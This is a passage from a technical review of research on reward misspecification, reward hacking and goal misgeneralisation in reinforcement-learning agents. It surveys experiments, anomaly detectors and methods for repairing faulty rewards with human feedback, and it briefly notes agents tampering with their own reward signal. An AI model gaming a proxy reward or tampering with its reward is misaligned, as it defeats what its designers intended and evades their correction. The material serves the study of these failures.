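For years, most of the evidence that rewards fail outside their tests came from single cases, such as the boat in CoastRunners. Those cases show that such failures happen, but not how often they happen or what causes them. Around 2022, researchers began measuring them. A reward that has passed its tests may later be used with a more capable agent, a different algorithm, a fresh training run or a new environment, and it can work after one of these changes but fail after another.

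Researchers who studied faulty rewards mostly changed the agent and kept the environment the same. Those who moved agents to new environments mostly gave them correct rewards. Only one small experiment took rewards that people had just written and tested them in easier and harder layouts.

### More capable agents in the same environment

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave faulty rewards to agents of increasing capability. They used simulators of highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, as well as the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each paired with a true reward that the agents never received. Four proxies gave the right features the wrong weights, for instance by penalising lane changes too little. Another four used the wrong measure for what the designer cares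 about, such as average speed instead of average commute time. The ninth measured speed only near the point where a ramp joins the highway.

The speed proxy produced the clearest failure. The agent controls cars that have to merge from the ramp, which slows the traffic already on the highway. Small neural networks learned to merge anyway. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten drive at 25 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine can drive at 30, so the average speed rises to 27 although one car never arrives. (These figures are invented.)

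Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. On five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. On four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. A designer who extrapolated the trend from smaller agents would have had little warning of these drops. The results quantify an earlier argument by Krakovna and colleagues that a stronger optimiser can find faults that a weaker one misses.

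Adding parameters is only one way to make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, one proxy penalised jerky movement too little, and training on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The summary of the nine proxies still lists this one as harmless, apparently because larger networks did no damage there. The label therefore mainly reflects the effect of network size, which the researchers varied most. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same while the true reward fell.

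Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward can fail to catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs, both for agents early in training and for trained ones. It was positive for nearly every proxy, but the agents still exploited several of those proxies. The correlation was also lower for the trained agents, so a check made early in training would overestimate how well the proxy tracks the true reward later.

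One of the five failures depends on whose preferences count. In the insulin simulator, the proxy measures medical risk, while the "true" reward is the cost to a patient with little money. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might have preferred that treatment.

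### Detecting the change in behaviour

In practice the true reward may be unavailable, so Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector program could recognise a bad policy without it. They gave each detector a reference policy, a small network with acceptable but unremarkable behaviour. At regular intervals during a run, the detector compared the probabilities that the tested policy and the reference policy gave to each action, using one of two standard distance measures (Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger). It took either the average distance over the run or the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

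The score is the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more anomalous than a random acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
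| Merging, wrong measure | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, wrong measure | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task, and a designer wouldn't know in advance which detector suited the fault in her reward. The samples were also small. With 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, there are only 21 pairs to compare, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones, which would presumably have been the hardest to classify.

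These detectors also have a flaw in principle, because they measure how far a policy departs from the reference policy, and an excellent policy would depart from it too. Later researchers used the same simulators to repair rewards, starting from the reference policy. The network sizes at which behaviour changed are only of historical interest, since the reference networks had hidden layers of between 4 and 96 units.

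### Different algorithms and settings

Knox and colleagues had suspected that trial and error fits a reward to one learning algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave that suspicion a definition and tested it. They call the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment a learning context. Let D be all the contexts that matter and D₁ the few in which the designer tested her reward. A reward r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

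E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] but E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D],

where M is the true score of the trained agent. In words, r₁ beats r₂ in the designer's tests and loses to it overall.

A reward is overfitted only if it beat a better reward in testing and then failed later. The delivery robot's grass weight of −3 is not overfitted to the first yard compared with a weight of −50, because both do equally well there. The weight of −3 still passes its tests and fails later, because the first yard did not test the grass weight.

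The experiments used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with the hungry and thirsty animal. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true score is again the number of steps on which the animal isn't hungry. Thirst, which prevents the animal from eating, has a 10% chance of returning at each step. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed with thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and discarded rewards for which the best plan was obviously to stay at the water and drink, which left 5,196 candidates.

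They trained ten agents on each candidate with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and ranked the candidates by true score. They then changed a setting and ranked the candidates again. For a smaller set of 107 human-written rewards, they compared four algorithms, including the widely used PPO and A2C. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

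| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A τ of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 also beats it at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. Some sensitivity to the discount factor makes sense, because food and water can be 16 steps apart in this grid. A meal 16 steps away keeps 85% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 but only about one part in 65,000 at 0.5, so a small bonus near the water matters far more at 0.5.

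These correlations probably overstate the problem. The score adds up everything the agent ate during training, so a reward can rank low just because agents learn slowly from it. Ten runs per reward also give a noisy estimate, and noise pulls a rank correlation towards zero. When Booth and colleagues repeated some comparisons with 1,000 runs each, the reward that had ranked first at a discount factor of 0.99 beat the original 0.8 winner at 0.8. It was also competitive at 0.5, so at least one candidate did well at all three settings.

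The most striking individual result also shrank. One reward had scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 new runs of each, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a ninefold difference for the same reward in the same grid.

The definition covers environments, but these experiments varied only algorithms and their settings. Only the part of the study that involved people shows what happens when the layout changes.

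### Experts in easy and hard layouts

Of 24 practitioners who answered a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Seven had seen their agent exploit a loophole in it. The researchers then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could on the grid. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and the settings, and tried an average of about four rewards each. All but one added shaping, although the true score alone would have been enough for every algorithm on offer.

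The headline figure, that 68% overfitted their reward, refers to 15 of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Those 15 are half of the full group. A participant counted as overfitting if any reward they had discarded beat their final choice by 20,000 points with at least one of three algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that is four more fed steps per 200-step episode, which is a low threshold, but some cases far exceeded it. One participant discarded a reward that earned 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that earned 1,031.

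The other result bears more directly on deployment. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each submitted reward in every layout, then checked whether that policy ate as much as the best policy for the true score. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 (47%) did, and the study describes the other 53% as failing to encode the task. At least 11 rewards therefore worked in the easy layouts and failed in a hard one, in a game with a four-number reward and no missing features.

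One participant's reward shows how distance alone can turn a good reward into a bad one. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An animal that stays at the water drinking earns about 0.5 per step. Compared with staying, a trip to the food gains 0.5 for each step the animal is fed and loses 0.55 for each step it walks back hungry and thirsty.

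If the food is d steps away, the animal arrives without getting thirsty with probability 0.9^d and then eats for about 10 steps. If it turns back as soon as it gets thirsty, it spends an average of 10 · (1 − 0.9^d) steps thirsty. Ignoring discounting, this gives:

| Distance from water to food | Fed steps per trip | Thirsty steps per trip | Gain over staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 7.3 | 2.7 | +2.2 |
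| 9 steps | 3.9 | 6.1 | −1.4 |

At 3 steps the best policy makes the trip, and at 9 steps it drinks until the episode ends and never eats. This agrees with Booth and colleagues, who found that reward valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners and invalid when they were in opposite ones. By this rough calculation, the switch comes at about 6 steps.

None of the four numbers looks wrong by itself. Being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and the other two states are in between. Most participants (83%) graded states this way, by how good each one is to be in. But the agent maximises total reward, so a mediocre state that it can occupy for 200 steps may be worth more than a good one that it has to take risks to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. One of them had written the reward above, despite remarking that a positive reward for being hungry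 but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for inverse reward design, because their participants' rewards were good evidence about the layouts the participants worked in and poor evidence about other layouts. But inverse reward design assumes that errors are random, while people who judge steps one at a time systematically reward tolerable states too highly. Booth and colleagues suggest building such habits into the inference.

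A more direct remedy is to have people judge whole runs, as in the alignment score of Muslimani and colleagues, which helped practitioners choose better rewards for this same animal:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number that they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. In their example of a car, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A gamble with a 10% chance of crashing is then worth 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. If a person would rather stay parked but agrees with the reward's ranking of the other five pairs, the reward scores (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

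Of the 11 practitioners in that study, 82% preferred having the score to seeing only the reward functions. In the thirsty animal example, the score would reveal the fault as soon as someone compared 200 steps of drinking with a few trips to a distant meal. It would not reveal the fault if the food was nearby in every layout used for the runs.

### A fresh training run

A system that learns a reward from comparisons usually trains an agent at the same time, and people judge clips of that agent's behaviour. Researchers then report how well that agent performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether the learned reward could also train a new agent. They froze the reward, trained an agent on it from scratch, and scored that agent by the true reward. They kept the environment the same and, in their main experiment, the algorithm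 too.

That experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is mostly its forward speed. A program made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, following the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. The longer the original agent had trained, the better it ran and the worse the new agents did.

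McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips being compared explain this. An agent that trains longer between rounds of questions soon runs well, so most comparisons are between two good runs. The reward then learns to tell good runs from very good ones, and gets little information about how to tell a first step from a fall. The original agent no longer needs that information, but a new agent does, because it starts out falling over.

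In a second environment, the learned reward attracted agents to the wrong place. A 20 × 20 grid had an inner and an outer room, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. Because the original agents stayed there, few clips showed the outer room, and the learned reward for that room was close to arbitrary. Sometimes it included a high value that no comparison had contradicted. Among new agents trained on a single reward network, some did much better than the original agent, and almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

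When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original, and the original agents performed about the same as before. The networks tend to give falsely high values to different squares. If one network scores an unvisited square at +20 and the other four score it at 0, the average is +4, which may be less than the inner room offers. Averaging would not help against a mistake that all five networks share.

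In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm new agents. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their tasks were simple and that larger systems may fail for other reasons. Even so, anyone who uses a learned reward to train an agent in a new building is starting a new training run, and that alone can make the reward fail, even if the new building is just like the old one.

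### Correct rewards in new environments

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed the environment but kept the reward correct. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

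Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels fixed much of this, with the agent going for it far more reliably. The agent's reliance on position was harder to remove in a maze where it had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a growing region in one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

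An agent's internal estimates can also give a misleading picture of its goal. The CoinRun agent has one component that chooses actions and another that predicts future reward. The predictions were highest just in front of the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 runs that reached it, which showed that the two components had learned different wrong goals.

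The CoinRun failure looks worse when the agent is compared with a simple baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels and found that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent reached most of its coins by accident.

Armstrong and colleagues then tried a repair that used very little feedback. Their proprietary method uses unlabelled images from the new levels to construct two rewards that both fit the training data, in effect "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end". A person sees one picture for each and says which shows success. This is the same idea as asking about a pair of flights that the candidate rewards rank differently. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42%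 for an agent that maximised the average of the two rewards with no human answer. The method was tested on only one game. It was also not compared with an agent trained on randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures are due to the agent's goal.

The agent can also create the new environment itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld where it collects apples and needs shields against monsters. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced stretches without monsters and did not make this mistake. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the failure in CoinRun. They point out that they built many of their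 examples to fail, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues later worked out when ordinary training can miss a wrong goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the true and wrong goals call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average regret (the return it loses compared with the best policy) is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce this policy. If such levels make up a share β of deployment and the policy loses more than C in each, its average regret there is more than βC. With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, the average regret is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

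Their remedy is to train on the levels where the current policy's regret is highest. An agent that can observe which level it is in could in principle have zero regret in every level. So if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy's regret is at most ε in every level, however rare or common that level is in deployment. In their gridworlds, training on random levels produced wrong goals. Methods that searched for high-regret levels produced them less often, and the more advanced of these methods did best, but none was reliable in every case. The guarantee covers only levels that the designer can generate, and it requires the correct reward in all of them.

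### Telling a wrong reward from a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues separate the two faults by checking how the training reward scores the bad behaviour. A high score means the reward is wrong, and a low score means the learned goal is wrong. The same test distinguished the lawn-crossing robot from the bot-following agent, and it makes most of the experiments above easy to classify.

| Experiment | What changed | Score by the training reward | Where the fault lies |
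|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, merging cars | Size of the network | High | Reward |
| Booth and colleagues, opposite corners | Layout | The highest possible | Reward |
| McKinney and colleagues, two rooms | New agent | High | Learned reward |
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Position of the coin | Low | Learned goal |
| Shah and colleagues, monsters and shields | Length of the episode | Low | Learned goal |

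The row for Booth and colleagues gives especially clear evidence because they calculated the best policy for each reward directly, so problems in learning could not have caused the failures. Their comparisons of algorithms belong in neither category, since an agent with a low score may not have learned much.

*“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* disputes the distinction. ("Outer" alignment concerns the objective, and "inner" alignment concerns what the trained agent pursues.) It argues that if training succeeds in optimising its objective, any failure to transfer to deployment is a fault in that objective. This makes sense if the objective includes the choice of training levels. On that view, the designers of the CoinRun agent specified the wrong objective by putting every coin on the right, and the agent learned to do what they had specified.

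*Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) points out that a reward can score behaviour in a new environment only if it has a definite meaning there, and that after a large change there may be several reasonable ways to extend it. The essay proposes asking instead how much the rewards given in training would have to change to prevent the bad behaviour. The fault lies in the reward if correcting a few of them would be enough, and in how the agent generalises if even large corrections would hardly help. According to the essay, faulty rewards are likely to be the main problem when the new environment resembles the old one, and wrong goals when it is very different.

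Researchers also disagree about how to classify agents' tampering with their own reward signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats it as a possible form of goal misgeneralisation, while *Outer vs inner misalignment* puts it in a separate category.

Much of this dispute is about definitions, but the choice of repair depends partly on whether the agent still uses its reward function after training. A robot that plans each trip with its reward function will act on whatever value the function gives for a new lawn. A fixed policy no longer uses the reward, so its score in a new environment can't have caused its behaviour there. That score can instead be used to predict whether more training there with the same reward would help.

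One way to test whether the reward is at fault is to add some of the new layouts to training, leave the reward unchanged, and see whether the behaviour improves. In CoinRun, it improved when 2% of the training levels used the new layouts. The thirsty animal's behaviour could not improve this way, because drinking forever is the best policy for its reward when the food is far away. The test requires training in the new environment, or in a good simulation of it, and someone who can recognise an improvement.

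Even then, learned rewards blur the line between a wrong reward and a failure to generalise. In McKinney and colleagues' two rooms, every comparison came from the true reward, apart from random errors, yet the reward network gave high scores to squares it had never learned about. The new agent therefore had a wrong reward, and more training on it would have made matters worse. The reward was wrong because the network had failed to generalise from sound feedback, so the natural repair is to collect comparisons from the room that the clips left out.

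## Repairing a reward from human feedback (2023 to 2026)

More comparisons can fix a reward learned from human comparisons. A hand-written reward needs a different repair because much of it is often right. Replacing it with a learned reward would discard the parts that work, and a person would have to answer many questions to restore them. Between 2023 and 2026, several research groups instead kept the existing reward and used feedback to correct it where it misled the agent.

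### Marking bad behaviour and saying why

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, automate part of the loop in which a designer watches a trained agent and edits its reward. Their method, ITERS, needs a user who can recognise bad behaviour, but she doesn't have to know which formula would prevent it. Each round has five steps:

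1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on the current reward.
2. The system shows the user the ten runs that score highest under that reward.
3. The user marks stretches of bad behaviour and says why they are bad. She can point to a feature of the state, point to the actions, or write a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".
4. The system generates 10,000 variations of each marked stretch. It keeps whatever the user pointed to and randomises the rest.
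5. A neural network learns to predict how often the user has marked a given stretch, and its prediction becomes a penalty in the next round.

The agent then receives

r = R(s, a) − λ · N(last few steps),

where R is the written reward, N is the network's prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign but describes the term as a penalty.)

One of the three test environments is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step forward. Turning on the spot loses no points, so an agent trained on this reward spins forever. Suppose the goal is four steps straight ahead and an episode lasts 20 moves. Walking there scores 1 − 4 = −3 and spinning scores 0. The user marks four turns in a row. With λ = 0.1, every move from the fourth turn onwards now loses 0.1, so spinning scores −1.7, which is still better than walking. When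 the user marks the same pattern again in the next round, the penalty doubles, spinning scores −3.4, and the agent walks to the goal.

| Environment | What the written reward leaves out | What the user marks | Average number of marked stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | A cost for turning | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Highway | A cost for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.33 |
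| Inventory | The cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4.34 |

With the best value of λ, the agents in the grid and inventory tasks performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the highway task, total scores barely differed from the start, so Gajcin and colleagues tracked lane changes instead, which fell to the level of the agent trained on the true reward. The highway task needed far more feedback because a car can weave between lanes in many different ways.

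The results depend on λ. On the highway, the two smaller values failed to reduce lane changes within 50 rounds. In the grid, a λ of 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because a heavy penalty on every action also discourages good ones. The researchers compared several values against an agent trained on the true reward, but a designer doesn't have the true reward. A program supplied all the marks and explanations, and the researchers leave a study with real users to future work.

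The explanations let the system learn a lot from a few marks, but they can also spread a mistake. On the highway, the simulated user points to the car's sideways position, so the system randomises everything else, including the positions of the other cars. The network learns that frequent lane changes are bad whatever the traffic. That lesson should carry over to new roads, but it would also discourage a necessary swerve, as would the lane-change penalty in Knox and colleagues' review.

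### Checking the reasons behind a reward

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) has the system explain its reward to a tester, whereas in ITERS the user explains her judgement to the system. The method starts from a reward learned from ranked runs rather than a written one. In the paper's example, a driver always stops for people walking dogs, and the data contain no dog on its own. A reward that gives dogs no weight fits these data as well as one that gives them some. The system takes a familiar scene and shows how much each feature contributes to the reward. If the dog contributes almost nothing, the tester can see that the car might not stop for a stray. She then chooses the better of two explanations, and the system rules out the rewards that would produce the worse one.

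For a linear reward, each comparison of two random explanations halves the set of remaining candidates on average, so ten comparisons would remove 99.9% of them. Mahmud and colleagues point out that real explanations aren't random. Their experiments used 64 comparisons for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

They tested the corrected rewards in layouts with different starting positions and different dangerous areas. In a version of Lavaland, the average reward rose from −7.72 to −2.50, the best possible score. The results depended heavily on the type of explanation. With saliency maps, which show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not whether it raises or lowers it, the average in Lavaland reached only −5.50. In the task with the dogs, it fell to −15.6, much worse than the −4.19 the agent earned without explanations.

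For a linear reward, the most successful kind of explanation is the list of weights. The tester therefore compares lists of weights, which is close to the task people find hard in the first place. The experiments did not test how well people make this comparison.

### When the user is wrong about the world

A designer may know what she wants and still write the wrong reward because she is mistaken about what the agent's actions do. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider a designer who expects the agent to reach some states and avoid others, and who writes a reward whose best policies would meet those expectations if the world worked as she believes. They define the reward as misspecified if at least one of its best policies violates an expectation in the real world.

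The main example has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user has confused the two switches. Let a and b be the rewards for pressing switches A and B.

| | In the user's picture | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Switch A leads to | The safe state | The unsafe state |
| Switch B leads to | The unsafe state | The safe state |
| The agent reliably ends up safe if | a > b | b > a |

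No values of a and b satisfy both conditions, so any reward that looks right to the user sends the real agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of one true reward for both the intended environment and the actual one. They say this rules out methods that look for such a reward, such as inverse reward design. They propose that the agent recover the user's expectations instead, since "reach the safe state" means the same in both environments.

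### Finding out what the user expected

Their system assumes that its model of the user's picture of the world is correct and that she plans perfectly within that picture. Every policy that is best for her reward in that picture must then do what she wanted. The states she may have forbidden are therefore those that no best policy visits, and the states she may have set as goals are those that every best policy visits.

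The system finds both sets with linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints. Let x(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, and let x(s) be the total over all actions. A policy's return is then Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a). The values of x describe a real policy only if visits match arrivals in every state:

x(s) = [1 if s is the start] + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · T(s′, a′, s),

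where T is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. In the user's picture, the system first calculates the best return, V*. For each state sᵢ it then solves two problems:

- It maximises x(sᵢ) among policies whose return is V*. If the maximum is 0, the state is possibly forbidden.
- It looks for a policy with return V* and x(sᵢ) = 0. If none exists, the state is a possible goal.

Next the system switches to the real transition probabilities and looks for a policy that breaks as few of these possible expectations as it can. Each state gets a slack variable d ≥ 0 that measures the violation:

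minimise Σ d, with x(sᵢ) = dᵢ for possibly forbidden states and x(sⱼ) + dⱼ ≥ ε for possible goals.

The small number ε replaces the 0 in the published formula because every policy would satisfy the formula with 0. If the total is 0, the agent can act without asking anything. Otherwise the system asks the user about the states with positive slack, updates the two sets and solves the problem again.

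Suppose the user pictures a yard where three paving squares lead to the door. Every best route crosses all three squares and reaches the door, so all four are possible goals. No best route touches the lawn or the driveway, so both might be forbidden. In reality, a van is parked on the second square, so the robot has to miss that square and cross either the lawn or the driveway. It asks whether it must visit the square (no), whether it must avoid the lawn (yes) and whether it must avoid the driveway (no), and then delivers the parcel via the driveway.

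In the five kinds of gridworld that Mechergui and Sreedharan tested, the system asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average and took less than four minutes even on the largest maps. The minimax-regret method of Zhang, Durfee and Singh, which also asks about side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Every feature was marked as unknown, so it had to calculate an exponential number of policies.

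The system is guaranteed never to break an expectation, but only if its assumptions hold. A program answered the questions correctly from the true list of expectations. The user's picture was also known exactly, which would be hard with a real person. Answers about whether to visit or avoid a state also can't express a trade-off, such as accepting one square of grass to save 20 steps.

Two later papers develop the idea. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) looks for subgoals that a user left unstated because her understanding of the task differs from the agent's. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models descriptions of the agent and of what the user believes about it, then tests whether the models can find the discrepancies and ask questions that reveal what the user wants.

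### Can a single true reward survive the two switches?

The proof depends on rewarding the agent for pressing a switch. A defender of true rewards can instead reward the outcome, giving 1 point for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one. The agent then presses A in the user's picture and B in reality, which is the correct switch in each case.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's example rules out such a reward because rewards depend on a state and an action, and the agent can't act in the end states. But their definitions also count visits to a state by the actions taken there, so the agent can't meet even the expectation "reach the safe state" unless it can take some action there, if only "stay". With that action, a reward for staying in the safe state works in both worlds.

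A reward that depends only on the robot's current state can't always produce the behavior the user wants both in the environment she imagines and in the real one. Suppose she wants a robot to visit two rooms. She imagines that it enters room 1 first and may then move to room 2, which has no exit. In reality the order is reversed, and room 1 is the one with no exit. If each room gives a fixed reward per step, the robot leaves the first room only if the second gives more, so no choice of rewards works in both environments. Rewarding the first visit to each room solves this, but requires a record of where the robot has been. Someone who holds that the user has one true reward can always defend that view by letting the reward depend on more information, though it then looks much like a list of expectations.

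Inverse reward design can also handle the switches if it treats the environment the user wrongly imagined as the training environment. In that environment, her reward leads the agent to the safe state. If the features record which end state the agent reaches, the method infers that she values the safe one, and the agent presses B in the real environment. This requires knowing what the user believed, but so does Mechergui and Sreedharan's method. Their theorem is a good argument against transferring a reward for particular actions when the user may be wrong about what those actions do, but a much weaker one against a true reward that scores outcomes.

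### Adding a correction to the proxy

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, leave the designer's formula untouched and learn a correction g to add to it:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

Any true reward can take this form, so the formula alone assumes nothing. The hope is that the proxy is wrong about only a few transitions, so that g is easier to learn than a whole reward. The method, preference-based reward repair, also needs a reference policy, such as a set of simple rules or a system already in use. It repeats four steps:

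1. Train a policy on the current reward r̂, starting with g = 0.
2. Collect runs of this policy and runs of the reference policy.
3. Pair each run of one policy with each run of the other, and ask which of the two is better.
4. Learn g again from all the answers so far.

Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy helps because training pushes the policy toward whatever the proxy reward overrates. If the reference policy behaves more sensibly, people's answers show where the proxy is wrong.

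The loss for learning g has three parts:

L(g) = L_pref + λ₁ · mean over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean over D⁻ of g(τ_preferred)².

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss under the Bradley-Terry model, and g(τ) is the discounted sum of corrections along a run τ. D⁺ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks as the person does, and the second part discourages any correction on those pairs. D⁻ contains the pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and the third part discourages corrections to the run the person preferred.

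Suppose a racing agent can loop for points, which has a proxy return of 10, or finish the race, which has a proxy return of 6. The person prefers finishing. With λ₂ = 0.1, the loss for this pair is as follows.

| Correction | Loop | Finish | P(finish preferred) | Preference loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | σ(−4) = 0.02 | 4.02 | 0 | 4.02 |
| Lower looping by 6 | 4 | 6 | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
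| Raise finishing by 6 | 10 | 12 | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.1 · 6² = 3.6 | 3.73 |

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The two corrections fit the person's answer equally well, since both put finishing 2 points ahead of looping. The penalty applies only to changing the preferred run, so minimising the loss lowers the return for looping.

The choice affects what the agent tries next. Suppose the agent could also take a legitimate shortcut that nobody has seen yet, with a proxy return of 8. If the system lowers the return for looping to 4, the shortcut has the highest return, and the next policy tries it. If the system instead raises the return for finishing to 12, the next policy finishes the race as the reference policy does.

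This approach works best when the proxy gives too much reward, as it does in many known cases of reward hacking. Suppose instead that the proxy undervalues the best behaviour, a careful route, giving it a return of only 3. The agent tries the shortcut, the person prefers it to the reference policy's ordinary finish, and the proxy already ranks it higher too. The proxy is therefore not corrected, and the agent never tries the careful route. In a similar example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the repaired policy beats the reference policy but never becomes optimal.

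### Results in four tasks

They tested the method on four tasks from the reward-hacking benchmark that Pan and colleagues used.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real government measures | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Measures the cost of treatment, not health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
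| Traffic | Measures average speed, not commute time | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered if the agent stands at a sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

(The glucose task reverses Pan and colleagues' version, in which health risk was the proxy and cost was the true reward.)

After two corrections, the repaired reward produced much better policies than any other method in three of the four tasks, and in the fourth, traffic, it tied with learning a reward from scratch. By the end it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and it always outperformed the reference policy. A later check with nine runs per method confirmed a statistically significant advantage over every alternative at some stage of the repair in every task except traffic.

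The tomato task shows that learning a reward from scratch can fail even with a lot of feedback. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. In many of the 1,800 comparisons, the better run visited more tomatoes, and the system learned to reward the agent for being on any tomato square. The agent therefore found one tomato and stayed there.

The choice of runs and the new loss both contributed. With the ordinary preference loss, the method performed worse and less steadily in every task. In the tomato task, it gave high rewards to the tomatoes that the reference policy visited, and the agent ignored the rest.

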